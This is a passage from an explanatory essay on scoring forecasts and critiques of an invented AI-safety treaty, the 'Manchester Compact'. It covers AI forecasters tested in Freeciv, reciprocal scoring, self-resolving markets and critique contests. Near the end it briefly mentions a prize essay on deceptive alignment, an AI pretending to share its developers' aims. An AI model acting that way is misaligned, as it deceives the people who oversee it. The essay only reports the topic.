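Readers objected that traders would have to lock up large stakes for a tiny chance of earning anything, which is also a problem for bets on unlikely endorsements. They also noted that the scheme works only for decision-makers who agree to it, so someone who fears a lawsuit can't use it to predict the effects of being sued. Similarly, Britain can't commit the United States and China to decide on a treaty at random.

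Britain could still randomise smaller choices. To test whether compulsory reporting makes companies secretive, it could draw lots to decide which twenty of forty AI developers must report incidents in the first year. The supporter and the critic would forecast how many accounts of safety failures each group later publishes. Every forecast would get a score, and the difference between the groups would estimate the effect of compulsory reporting. With only forty developers the estimate would be rough, and it wouldn't show whether rival governments behave like companies under one government.

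Dynomight suggests a way to get more from such trials. A funder collects proposals for a hundred expensive experiments and opens a market on the result of each. It runs five at random, pays the traders who predicted those results correctly, and refunds trades in the other markets. It then uses the prices in those other markets to pick ten more experiments to run.

When nobody is willing to choose a policy at random, forecasters can sometimes use close votes instead. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is nearly even, since chance then largely decides the winner. If several legislatures vote on incident-reporting laws, forecasters could compare places where the law narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. But a narrow result may have effects of its own, because a law that passes by one vote is easier for companies to ignore and for the next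 government to repeal.

### AI forecasts over many branches

AI systems could make it practical to ask about many common causes at once, even all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables. Alexander reports that forecasting experts see this as a possible way to make causal forecasts, by checking whether the predicted outcome still changes when only the decision does. At $8 a forecast, covering all the combinations would cost about $8,200. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. Choosing the variables also remains difficult, and leaving out a common cause biases the forecasts no matter how many there are.

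The other approach is to ask for the causal answer directly. FutureSearch tells its system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker shortly before the decision, and to forecast each option assuming the rest of the world reacts realistically. The company bases its confidence on the reasoning it has seen from the system, not on a test against known effects, and acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the example about a legislative pause. The experts Alexander consulted were unenthusiastic about just telling an AI system to answer the causal question.

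It's hard to check either method in the real world, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can see this in a computer game, and have used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They save a game, change one thing, and play on from both the original and the altered save. The difference between the two futures is an estimate of the change's effect, which they can compare with an AI system's prediction.

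Lee and colleagues tested two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. For both changes, each of the nine AI models they tested was more accurate on average when it took the change into account than when it ignored it. But the forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.165 when the condition changed nothing and 0.360 with the real change of government, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

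A larger test gives a clearer picture. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, made eleven kinds of changes, to things like treasuries, research and diplomatic attitudes, and asked eleven models to predict the effects. They also made placebo changes that should have had little or no effect. A model's score for the size of the effects was

1 − (sum of errors in predicted effects) / (sum of actual effects)

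ignoring plus and minus signs in both sums. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who always predicts no effect gets 0. In the main test, all eleven models scored below zero and nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 did best, at −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but between 17% and 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice too large. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones.

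A forecaster can always score zero by predicting no effect, so randomness in the game doesn't explain these scores. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual on how the game works, its score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, so missing knowledge explains part of the failure. Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor predictor of skill at forecasting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities such as a civilisation's size, but it ranked behind several weaker forecasters at predicting the direction of an effect.

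Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not carry over to diplomats who bluff and adapt. Newer models may also do better. For now, the supporter and the critic should give some weight to an AI system's view of whether the compact would raise or lower the risk, and very little to its estimate of how much.

They can also borrow the placebo test. In one session, they ask how the chance of an accident would change if both countries endorsed the compact. In another, they ask how it would change if Britain moved the summit from Manchester to Leeds. If the system changes its forecast by a similar amount in both sessions, they should disregard both answers.

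### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can influence what governments do. Suppose governments endorse the compact if and only if a prominent forecast puts the chance of a major AI accident above 10%. In the invented case, endorsing the compact lowers that chance from 11% to 5.5%. A forecast of 11% would lead governments to endorse it, making the true chance 5.5%, while a forecast of 5.5% would lead them not to, making the true chance 11%. No published forecast can be right, and a critic whose warning persuaded governments to endorse the compact would look like an alarmist because the accident had become less likely.

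A conditional forecast avoids this because the pair "5.5% with the compact, 11% without it" is right whatever governments do after reading it. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (October 2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij proved that if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. Here, that means the forecast must affect accidents only through endorsement of the compact.

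The problem described in the theorem could arise with the compact. If the same forecast frightens AI developers into delaying a risky model, the chance of an accident without the compact may fall to 8%, making the 11% forecast wrong again. The supporter and the critic would then have to include the developers' reaction in the condition, doubling the number of forecasts.

The parties could also seal their forecasts until governments have decided. A sealed forecast can't change the outcome, which makes the record easier to interpret, but no one can use it as a warning. The parties could instead publish their conditional forecasts, which governments can use, and seal only their overall forecast of an accident.

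## When the answer would come too late

In the invented example, governments will decide on the Manchester Compact in November 2027, and a panel will judge in 2035 whether it has met its aim of enabling governments to detect a dangerous AI system and stop it in time. A forecast of that verdict could ordinarily be scored only about eight years after governments needed it. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward forecasters sooner. Each replaces the distant answer with a substitute, such as an earlier event or another group's forecast.

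### What goes wrong over long periods

Interest alone can keep the price of a long-dated contract far from the true probability. Suppose traders know that the compact has a 30% chance of meeting its aim, and that contracts pay out at the end of 2035, nine years from now. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, $1 received then is worth 70 cents today, so a "yes" contract is worth 21 cents (30% of 70 cents) and a "no" contract is worth 49 cents. Nobody wants to buy either for more than it is worth. Because the two prices add up to $1, "no" costs more than 49 cents whenever "yes" costs less than 51 cents. Traders who know the true probability will therefore leave the "yes" price alone if it is anywhere between 21 and 51 cents.

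| Contracts pay out at the end of | Value today of $1 paid then | Prices that nobody corrects, if the true probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 70¢ | 21¢ to 51¢ |
| 2050 | 39¢ | 12¢ to 73¢ |
| 2100 | 5¢ | 2¢ to 96¢ |

Returning the stakes with interest would remove most of the gap, though not for traders who expect to earn more elsewhere.

Forecasters may not live long enough to be rewarded for their accuracy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that in 1997 experts estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. The full answer will come in 2097, when probably none of those experts will be alive. Open Philanthropy points out that the data needed to score a forecast may also be missing, because an agency that reliably measures something when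 people make the forecast may no longer do so when it falls due.

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody can collect a bet on it afterwards. Forecasters can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so they get the best score by stating 0%, whatever they believe. A smaller catastrophe could have a similar effect by destroying the forecasting platform or the value of money. Ordinary scoring therefore works worst for critics who warn that a plan will end in disaster.

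### Settling early on an indicator

The supporter and the critic could settle the 2035 question at the end of 2028, using an event that both expect to be informative. In the supporter's forecast tree, the compact has a 60% chance of meeting its aim if the American and Chinese governments both endorse it and publish incident reports, and a 20.5% chance otherwise. They could agree to treat 60% or 20.5%, whichever applies, as the answer and score each forecast by its squared distance from that figure. The supporter, who gives the combined event a 24% chance, would get the best expected score by stating 30%, the supporter's real forecast.

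This works only if the parties agree on what the indicator implies. Suppose the critic gives the compact a 5% chance of meeting its aim whatever governments do by 2028, and a 1.5% chance that both will endorse it and publish. The critic's best forecast under these rules is

1.5% × 60% + 98.5% × 20.5% = 21%

The critic believes the probability is 5%, but reporting that number worsens their expected score. The score tests forecasts about governments and relies on an untested link to 2035.

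Good indicators are also hard to find. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and the best 2030 question in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk was expected to close only about 5% of the disagreement. Even indicators of the same thing can give conflicting results. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Someone who used only one of these indicators could have concluded that the forecasters were either too cautious or too bold about AI. Prieto also doubts that some of the indicators measured AI progress at all, such as one that tracked the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers,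 which mostly run numerical simulations.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing answer. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that may never get an answer, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for accuracy, the best way to predict its median is usually to work out the right answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

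But people could settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all three agree. They would win if they all wrote zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. However, if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win.

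Forecasters may also ignore what only they know. A forecaster who uses an obscure report will move away from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues propose making the groups large. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Larger groups don't help with a confidential diplomatic message about the compact, which nobody in the other group could find.

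In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring), a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group only by lottery. Median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that each person thought possible.

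A question about 2035 would be a harder test than those in the study, where participants could look up recent figures for most of the quantities they were forecasting and the superforecasters had their own prizes for accuracy.

Karger and colleagues' second study is closer to a dispute about a plan. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. They assumed that the government imposed each policy immediately and that nothing else changed at first, which avoids the selection bias in ordinary conditional forecasts. Reciprocal scoring can score these forecasts because it doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome.

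The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Their accuracy is less clear. The pooled forecast for 2020 without any sudden change of policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Later research supports their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order to be the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although the orders studied were often less strict.

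### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market doesn't need a separate group to predict. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one that works like this:

1. The market opens at some probability.
2. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and each state a probability.
3. After every report, a random draw decides whether the market stops.
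4. When it stops, the last report takes the place of the missing answer.
5. The last few traders get a flat fee. Each earlier trader gains or loses money according to how much better or worse their report predicted the last one than the report before theirs did.

Let r be the last report, q a trader's own report and q₀ the report before it. The trader receives

b × [r ln (q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln ((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

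This is what a trader would earn from Hanson's automated market maker, except that r can be any probability instead of only 1 for yes or 0 for no. In an invented market on whether the compact will meet its aim, b is $1,000 and the market happens to stop after five reports:

| Report | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50% | none |
| First | 40% | $61 |
| Second | 20% | −$7 |
| Third | 35% | $23 |
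| Fourth | 28% | flat fee |
| Fifth | 30% | flat fee |

The second trader loses money because, under the logarithmic rule, 20% scores slightly worse than 40% as a prediction of 30%. If everyone had repeated the opening 50%, they would have earned only the flat fee.

The market stops at random because the last trader determines what the others earn, and a trader who knew they would be last could take bribes. The flat fees guard against exaggeration. Later traders treat the third report as evidence, and two confident reports that agree pay better than two uncertain ones, so the third trader might exaggerate to make the last report more confident. Enough independent evidence from later traders would outweigh the exaggeration, so the market pays by score only those who reported well before the end.

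Two later reports are probably too few. Suppose each trader has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 later reports would guarantee that no trader could expect lying to shift the last report by more than one percentage point. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives an upper limit. But the average Manifold market in the manipulation experiment had only 27 traders altogether.

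The proof also assumes a common prior, meaning that traders with the same evidence would all give the same probability. Traders rely on this whenever they interpret an earlier report. If the third trader moves the probability from 20% to 35%, the fourth has to work out what evidence would justify that change. Without a common prior, the fourth can't tell whether the third had new evidence or a different view of the world. The traders' evidence must also be independent once the true answer is fixed, which would fail if many of them relied on the same AI model. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market with real traders, and they name empirical tests as the most important next step.

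### Predicting a later verdict

Forecasters can also predict what experts will conclude once more evidence is available. A panel might study the compact in 2030, when it could read the first incident reports and ask inspectors whether companies had cooperated. Studying every objection would cost a lot, but the panel needs to judge only a random sample. Suppose a sponsor collects forecasts on 100 objections, draws ten at random after forecasting closes, and multiplies the payments for those forecasts by ten. Forecasters expect to earn the same as if the panel had judged all 100, and because they don't know which objections will be drawn, they can't pick out any that deserve less effort.

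Ozzie Gooen and Jacob Lagerros tried this approach in an experiment described in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about the accuracy of historical claims, and she then evaluated a random subset. The organisers could make the subset as small as they liked, so her time didn't limit the number of claims. *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* offers the experiment as inspiration for more rigorous studies, not as a substitute for them.

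A "resolution council" would do the same job for questions that no official source can settle. Its members would give their best good-faith estimate of, for instance, how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI by 2040. But its proposers conceded that the council might know no more than the forecasters about how much extinction risk a training run had created. Predicting the council's verdict is useful only if its members will have learned something by the time they give it.

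There is better evidence that people can predict measured results. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* examines forecasts of research findings, including forecasts for 66 projects whose results are known. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. A verdict on whether the compact has worked would be partly a matter of opinion and could depend on who sits on the panel. The supporter and the critic should therefore choose its members, or a rule for choosing them, before anyone forecasts.

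### Accuracy over decades

Reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters with good records, and those records come from questions that resolved quickly. It takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, according to *The forecasting proficiency test*. Little is known about whether people who do well on such questions also do well on questions that take decades to resolve.

In the 2022 existential risk tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their long-term risk forecasts. This doesn't show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because nobody knows yet which long-term forecasts are right. The next wave of questions resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years. In the AI tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasts were not clearly worse for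 longer periods, but the analysis compared periods of less than one year with periods of about two.

Tetlock and colleagues have much longer records. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), scores the forecasts by the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and separating the two perfectly scores 1.

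| | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons forecast more accurately than the generalists at both five and 25 years. On borders, expertise gave no clear advantage, and accuracy fell faster. This suggests that a group's early success on a subject helps predict its later success on that subject.

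The evidence is thin, however. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The short and long forecasts also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests counted towards both the five-year and the 25-year forecasts from 1997, so some of the apparent long-range skill is short-range skill counted again. Luck may have mattered too. On average, the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and their advantage would have vanished if it had done so and prompted its neighbours to follow.

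Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Whether rival states keep an agreement may be such a subject, but whether anyone can control the AI systems of 2035 probably isn't, and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the 2022 tournament, reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The article attributes this to people searching more freely for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing score is a long way off. The pattern could also arise without bias, if these participants expected AI to change the world slowly at first and then very quickly. But that expectation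 doesn't as easily explain why they also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, an error that would have cost them money under reciprocal scoring.

### The critic in the minority

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets never compare a forecast with what happened, so they can reward a shared mistake. This is a serious problem for a critic whom few people agree with. Suppose the critic gives the compact a 5% chance of meeting its aim and correctly expects the other group's median to be 30%. An honest forecast has a squared error of (0.05 − 0.30)², or 0.0625, against that median, while forecasting 30% has an error of zero. If the panel's verdict in 2035 determined the score instead, and 5% was the true probability, forecasting 30% would worsen the critic's expected Brier score by 0.0625.

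How much this matters depends on why the critic disagrees. A critic who has evidence that others lack, such as a history of China's promises in earlier agreements, can publish it before the forecasts, and the others may change their minds. But the critic may instead start from the belief that rival states never give up a military advantage. In that case the assumption of a common prior fails, and perhaps no document would persuade the others.

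Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, examine this failure in self-resolving markets. If two groups have different priors, traders in one group may earn or lose money according to the other group's view of the world. For example, nine traders in ten might believe 30% and the tenth 5%, with neither side able to persuade the other. If everyone else reports honestly, the expected last report is

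0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%

A minority trader who wants to make money should therefore report 27.5%. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market doesn't generally reward honesty when priors differ, and that it might work like a vote. They suggest settling the market only if the last few reports are close together, which would at least prevent a divided market from paying out as if everyone agreed.

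In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed it admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the difference at only 15% on average. The difference might have been larger if the two teams had disagreed more about the policies.

A later panel can help a critic whose argument will look stronger with time, but the critic still has to predict the judges' verdict. Suppose the critic is almost sure that the compact will fail, but thinks there is an even chance that a panel in 2030 will call it a success. The critic gets the best expected score by forecasting 50%. A critic who disagrees with everyone can get full credit for being right only when the forecast is about an observable event, such as whether the two governments publish incident reports. The supporter and the critic should therefore use such events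 wherever they can, even though they leave much of the 2035 question unanswered.

For the rest, they can ask each forecaster for their own probability, which earns nothing for now, and a prediction of the other group's median, which determines the payment. The critic would answer 5% and 30%. People may take less care over an unpaid answer, but they have no financial reason to disguise it. Publishing every forecaster's own probability beside the median would also show readers how far any minority is from the majority. In 2035, the parties can score the critic's 5% against the panel's verdict in the ordinary way.

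## Scoring the critique and judging whether the exercise was worth it

When a question about the Manchester Compact resolves, the critique's score is the critic's logarithmic score minus the supporter's. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits:

Score = log₂ (critic's probability of the result / supporter's probability of the result)

A positive score favours the critic and a negative one favours the supporter. The fraction in brackets is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability the critic gave to the actual result divided by the probability the supporter gave it. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, so 1 bit means a ratio of 2 and 3 bits a ratio of 8.

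| Result | Critic's probability | Supporter's probability | Likelihood ratio | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: they don't both endorse | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Question 1: both endorse | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −2 |
| Question 2: at least one doesn't publish | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Question 2: both publish | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | −2 |

Readers use a likelihood ratio to update the opinion they already had. If someone thought the supporter was four times as likely to be right, a "no" on question 1 would lead them to divide 4 by 1.5, and they would still favour the supporter by 2.7 to 1. The ratio also compares only these two forecasts, and both may be poor. For example, the critic gave a 10% chance of endorsement on question 1, but gains on average whenever the true chance is below 23%.

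MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a difference in logarithmic scores can be read as winnings. Suppose the critic bets $100 at the supporter's odds, putting $90 on "no" at 60 cents a contract and $10 on "yes" at 40 cents. The critic ends up with $150 if the answer is no and $25 if it is yes, in each case $100 multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The critic's total is the sum of the scores on the two questions. If both countries endorse the compact but one doesn't publish a report, the critic loses 2 bits on question 1 and gains 1.09 on question 2, for a total of −0.91. The critic's original complaint, that governments would sign and carry on as before, would have come true, but the total would still be negative because the critic had also been confident that the two countries wouldn't sign. The parties should therefore publish the score for each question beside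 the total.

### How many questions it takes

The critic's beliefs give question 1 an expected score of 0.9 × 0.585 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.33 bits. Question 2 would have an expected score of 0.62 bits if it were sure to count, but the critic gives it a 90% chance of annulment, which reduces the expected score to 0.06 bits.

Suppose the parties start from even odds and want odds of 20 to 1 before they call the matter settled. Reaching those odds takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of evidence, or about 13 independent questions like question 1. It would take about 70 questions like question 2, and the critic would expect 63 of those to be annulled.

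These are averages. If the critic's probabilities are exactly right, 13 questions like question 1 have a 62% chance of producing odds of 20 to 1 and a 13% chance of leaving the supporter ahead. With 30 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to 93%.

The parties will be tempted to check the total after every result and stop when it looks good, which makes a false alarm more likely with an ordinary significance test. The likelihood ratio is safer. If the supporter's probabilities are right, and each takes the earlier answers into account, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in the critic's favour is at most 5%, however often they check. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, and Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed tests that give the same protection without assuming that either forecaster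 is right. Choe and Ramdas's test is for whether one forecaster has been better on average. When they applied it to 25,165 baseball games that the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers had both forecast, it took about 10,000 games for the evidence to clearly favour the bookmakers.

Thirteen questions can be enough for the compact because the critic and the supporter disagree so much. If they gave 35% and 40%, the critic would expect each question to provide only 0.0076 bits of evidence, and they would need about 570 questions. Other estimates are also in the hundreds when the differences are small. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasters, calculates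 that reliably detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's takes about 350 resolved questions.

Picking the best of many critics is harder than comparing two. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. When one contestant's typical error was 10 points and another's was 15, the better one won about three times in four. But in a tournament of 300 contestants with typical errors from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters gave similar answers and so got similar scores, while a few of the many weaker ones scored better because their errors happened to go in the right direction. Aldous assumed, unrealistically, that contestants' errors were independent, and the effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that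 its top-scoring critic is its best one.

It also shouldn't give that critic the only prize. MacKay notes that near the end of a contest, people who are slightly behind do better by exaggerating and hoping for luck, so any reward should be proportional to the score. MacKay also sees no fair way to compare scores on different sets of events, so a critic who scores 3 bits on one plan isn't necessarily better than one who scores 1 bit on another.

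### Correlated questions and weights

Suppose the critic proposes five versions of question 1, with slightly different definitions of "endorse", and all five resolve no. Adding the scores gives 2.9 bits, a likelihood ratio of 7.6. But if the five answers were bound to be the same, together they provide only 0.58 bits of evidence, as much as one version would alone. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in ForecastBench. Its statistical tests treat questions as independent, so they may overstate confidence in the ranking if accuracy is correlated within a topic.

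The parties can solve this by making each forecast conditional on the answers to the earlier questions. Once the first version has resolved no, both parties would give almost 100% to "no" on the other four, and those forecasts would add almost nothing to their scores. Question 2 already works this way. If the parties have to record all their forecasts on one day, they can group closely related questions and score only one from each group.

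Some questions also matter more to the plan than others, so the parties can multiply each score by a weight based on the question's value of information, which measures how far its answer is expected to move the forecast of the 2035 outcome. In the supporter's forecast tree, question 1 is worth about 8% of the maximum and question 2 adds about 3%. But the 3% already allows for the 60% chance that question 2 is annulled. Since an annulled question scores nothing, using 3% as the weight would count annulment twice. The weight should instead be the value of question 2 once both countries have endorsed the compact, which is about 7%.

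The critic's weights differ from the supporter's even if the critic accepts the supporter's estimates for the end of each branch. The critic is nearly sure how question 1 will turn out, so it is worth 1.4% of the maximum, compared with 4.9% for question 2 after an endorsement. Converting each party's values to shares and averaging them gives question 1 a weight of 38% and question 2 a weight of 62%. The larger weight on question 2 fits a remark in the *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that forecasts of conditional outcomes are often more useful for deciding what to do.

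The parties must fix the weights before any result comes in, or each will claim that the questions they won were the important ones. They may also inflate the value of questions they expect to win, so an outsider should check their estimates. The weighted total measures how well the critic did on the questions that matter most to the plan. It is no longer a likelihood ratio, so the evidence about whose forecasts were better comes from the unweighted total.

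### Easy questions, vague critics and missed dates

A forecaster can get an excellent average Brier score by answering easy questions, such as whether Britain will still belong to the G20 in 2028. Using the difference in logarithmic scores mostly prevents this, because neither party gains if both say 99%. But a critic can still choose questions that a particular supporter is likely to get wrong. If the supporter is always too optimistic about deadlines, the critic could propose ten questions about whether officials will publish drafts on time, and win most of them without testing whether the compact would work. Each party should therefore propose half the questions, and questions that barely affect the 2035 forecast should get weights close to zero.

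Critics can also answer many questions and publicise only the ones they got right. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark guards against this by having forecasters publish a code computed from their forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline they reveal both, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the forecasts haven't changed. If a forecaster never reveals them, the published code is still on the record.

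A critic who never gives a probability can't get a bad score. Coefficient Giving observes that "probably" might mean 60% or 90%. On question 1, a critic who wrote that the two countries "probably won't" both endorse the compact could claim success after a "no" and point to "probably" after a "yes". The supporter could ask three outsiders to read the critique and estimate the probability its author had in mind, then invite the critic to correct the figure. If the critic declines, the record should list "no forecast" and show the outsiders' estimate separately. A critic may also avoid risk by copying the supporter's 40%. That earns a score of zero, which is fair because the two no longer disagree about the question.

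People can easily mistake a missed date for a refuted argument. Under the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, its author predicted that several claims in the *AI 2027* scenario would prove wrong even with twice as much time, and that AI safety advocates would look like the boy who cried wolf. One of these claims is that by June 2027 most people at the scenario's leading AI company can no longer contribute anything useful. Someone on the scenario's side guessed in reply that if this happened in 2030 instead, many people would still give its authors some credit. Both could be right, because the June 2027 forecast would deserve a bad score but the argument that AI will take over AI research would not have been refuted.

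The compact has the same problem. If the United States and China both endorse it in February 2028, question 1 resolves no and the critic gains 0.58 bits, even though the claim that they would never both sign was false. The parties can ask question 1 with several deadlines, such as the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2030, and treat each later deadline as a conditional question because the answers are correlated. If the supporter loses on the first deadline and wins on the second, the supporter was wrong mainly about timing.

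### Critiques that change the plan

The most useful critique may score badly because it leads to a fix in the plan. Suppose the critic argues that governments won't publish incident reports because they face no consequences for failing to do so. Britain then adds a clause under which a secretariat names every government whose report is late. The United States and China endorse the amended text, and both publish. If the parties score the original forecasts, the critic loses 2 bits, even though the objection helped to make the compact work.

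The original forecasts should apply only to the original plan. When an amendment changes the step that a critique attacked, the parties annul the old question, record new probabilities for the amended version, and credit the critique separately. Someone neutral should decide whether the change is substantial, because the supporter could otherwise escape a losing question by making a trivial amendment. No one should annul a question after its answer has become obvious.

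One way to measure the credit is by how much the amendment improves the plan's prospects. Suppose the new clause raises the supporter's forecast for question 2 from 60% to 70%. In the supporter's tree, the chance that the compact meets its aim after both countries endorse it rises from 48% to 51%. The chance of endorsement is 40%, so the overall forecast rises by 1.2 points, from 30% to 31.2%. This assumes the clause doesn't make either country less likely to sign.

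That figure is a forecast and may be wrong. The supporter may also exaggerate it to look generous or understate it to avoid admitting a mistake, so outside forecasters should also compare the two versions, without being told which came first. The plan's author should name the critique that prompted each change, since critics may claim credit for changes that were already planned.

### Contests with judges

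Judges can reward a critique within weeks. AI-Plans, a website where people post and criticise plans for making AI systems safe, has run several judged critique contests. Its plans are mostly technical, but the method would work for governance plans too. According to the funding page *AI-Plans.com*, the site had more than 180 plans and its contests had received over 110 submissions. Judges saw the critiques without their authors' names.

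*AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* describes a contest with $500 in prizes that put accuracy first among its criteria, starting with whether the critique represented its target correctly. *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* listed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a DeepMind researcher among the judges for a December contest. But finding enough judges can be difficult. *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* appealed for volunteers when 11 of more than 40 critiques had reached the final round.

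Outside the contests, the site's users vote on critiques, and trusted users' votes count for more. A plan's score is the total for critiques that describe its strengths minus the total for those that describe its vulnerabilities (*AI-Plans.com*). This score depends partly on how many people have criticised the plan. An author can also choose which critiques to address and post a new version of the plan. This would provide the record of amendments that a forecasting exercise needs.

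Larger prizes don't enable judges to check a critique's forecasts. Open Philanthropy awarded two $50,000 first prizes in a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI. A $37,500 second prize went to an essay whose title put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims, at under 1%. Judges could assess the essay's reasoning but couldn't check that number.

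Judging and forecasting suit different parts of a critique. Judges can decide whether it describes the plan fairly and whether its evidence supports its conclusion, even when an objection needs no forecast. They can't know whether governments will publish incident reports, and if they all share the plan's assumptions, they may mark down a critic who rejects those assumptions. An organisation could have judges assess every critique, then write forecasting questions only for the ones they rate highest. If it also wrote questions for a few of the others, chosen at random, it could check years later whether the judges' favourites had better forecasting scores.

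### The dispute over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a former top-ranked trader on Manifold, argued that forecasting had failed to justify its cost. It was aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and time. The post estimated that the movement's funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and that people had put in thousands of person-years of work. Most of the money had gone to platforms, tools and research. If forecasts were useful, the post argued, funders would pay forecasting teams directly or subsidise markets on important questions.

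The author's main evidence was that they could point to hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. By comparison, they could cite hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities. The author saw forecasting as a game that feels like work. Some of the details were wrong. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, replied that it had never received millions in funding, and the author accepted the correction.

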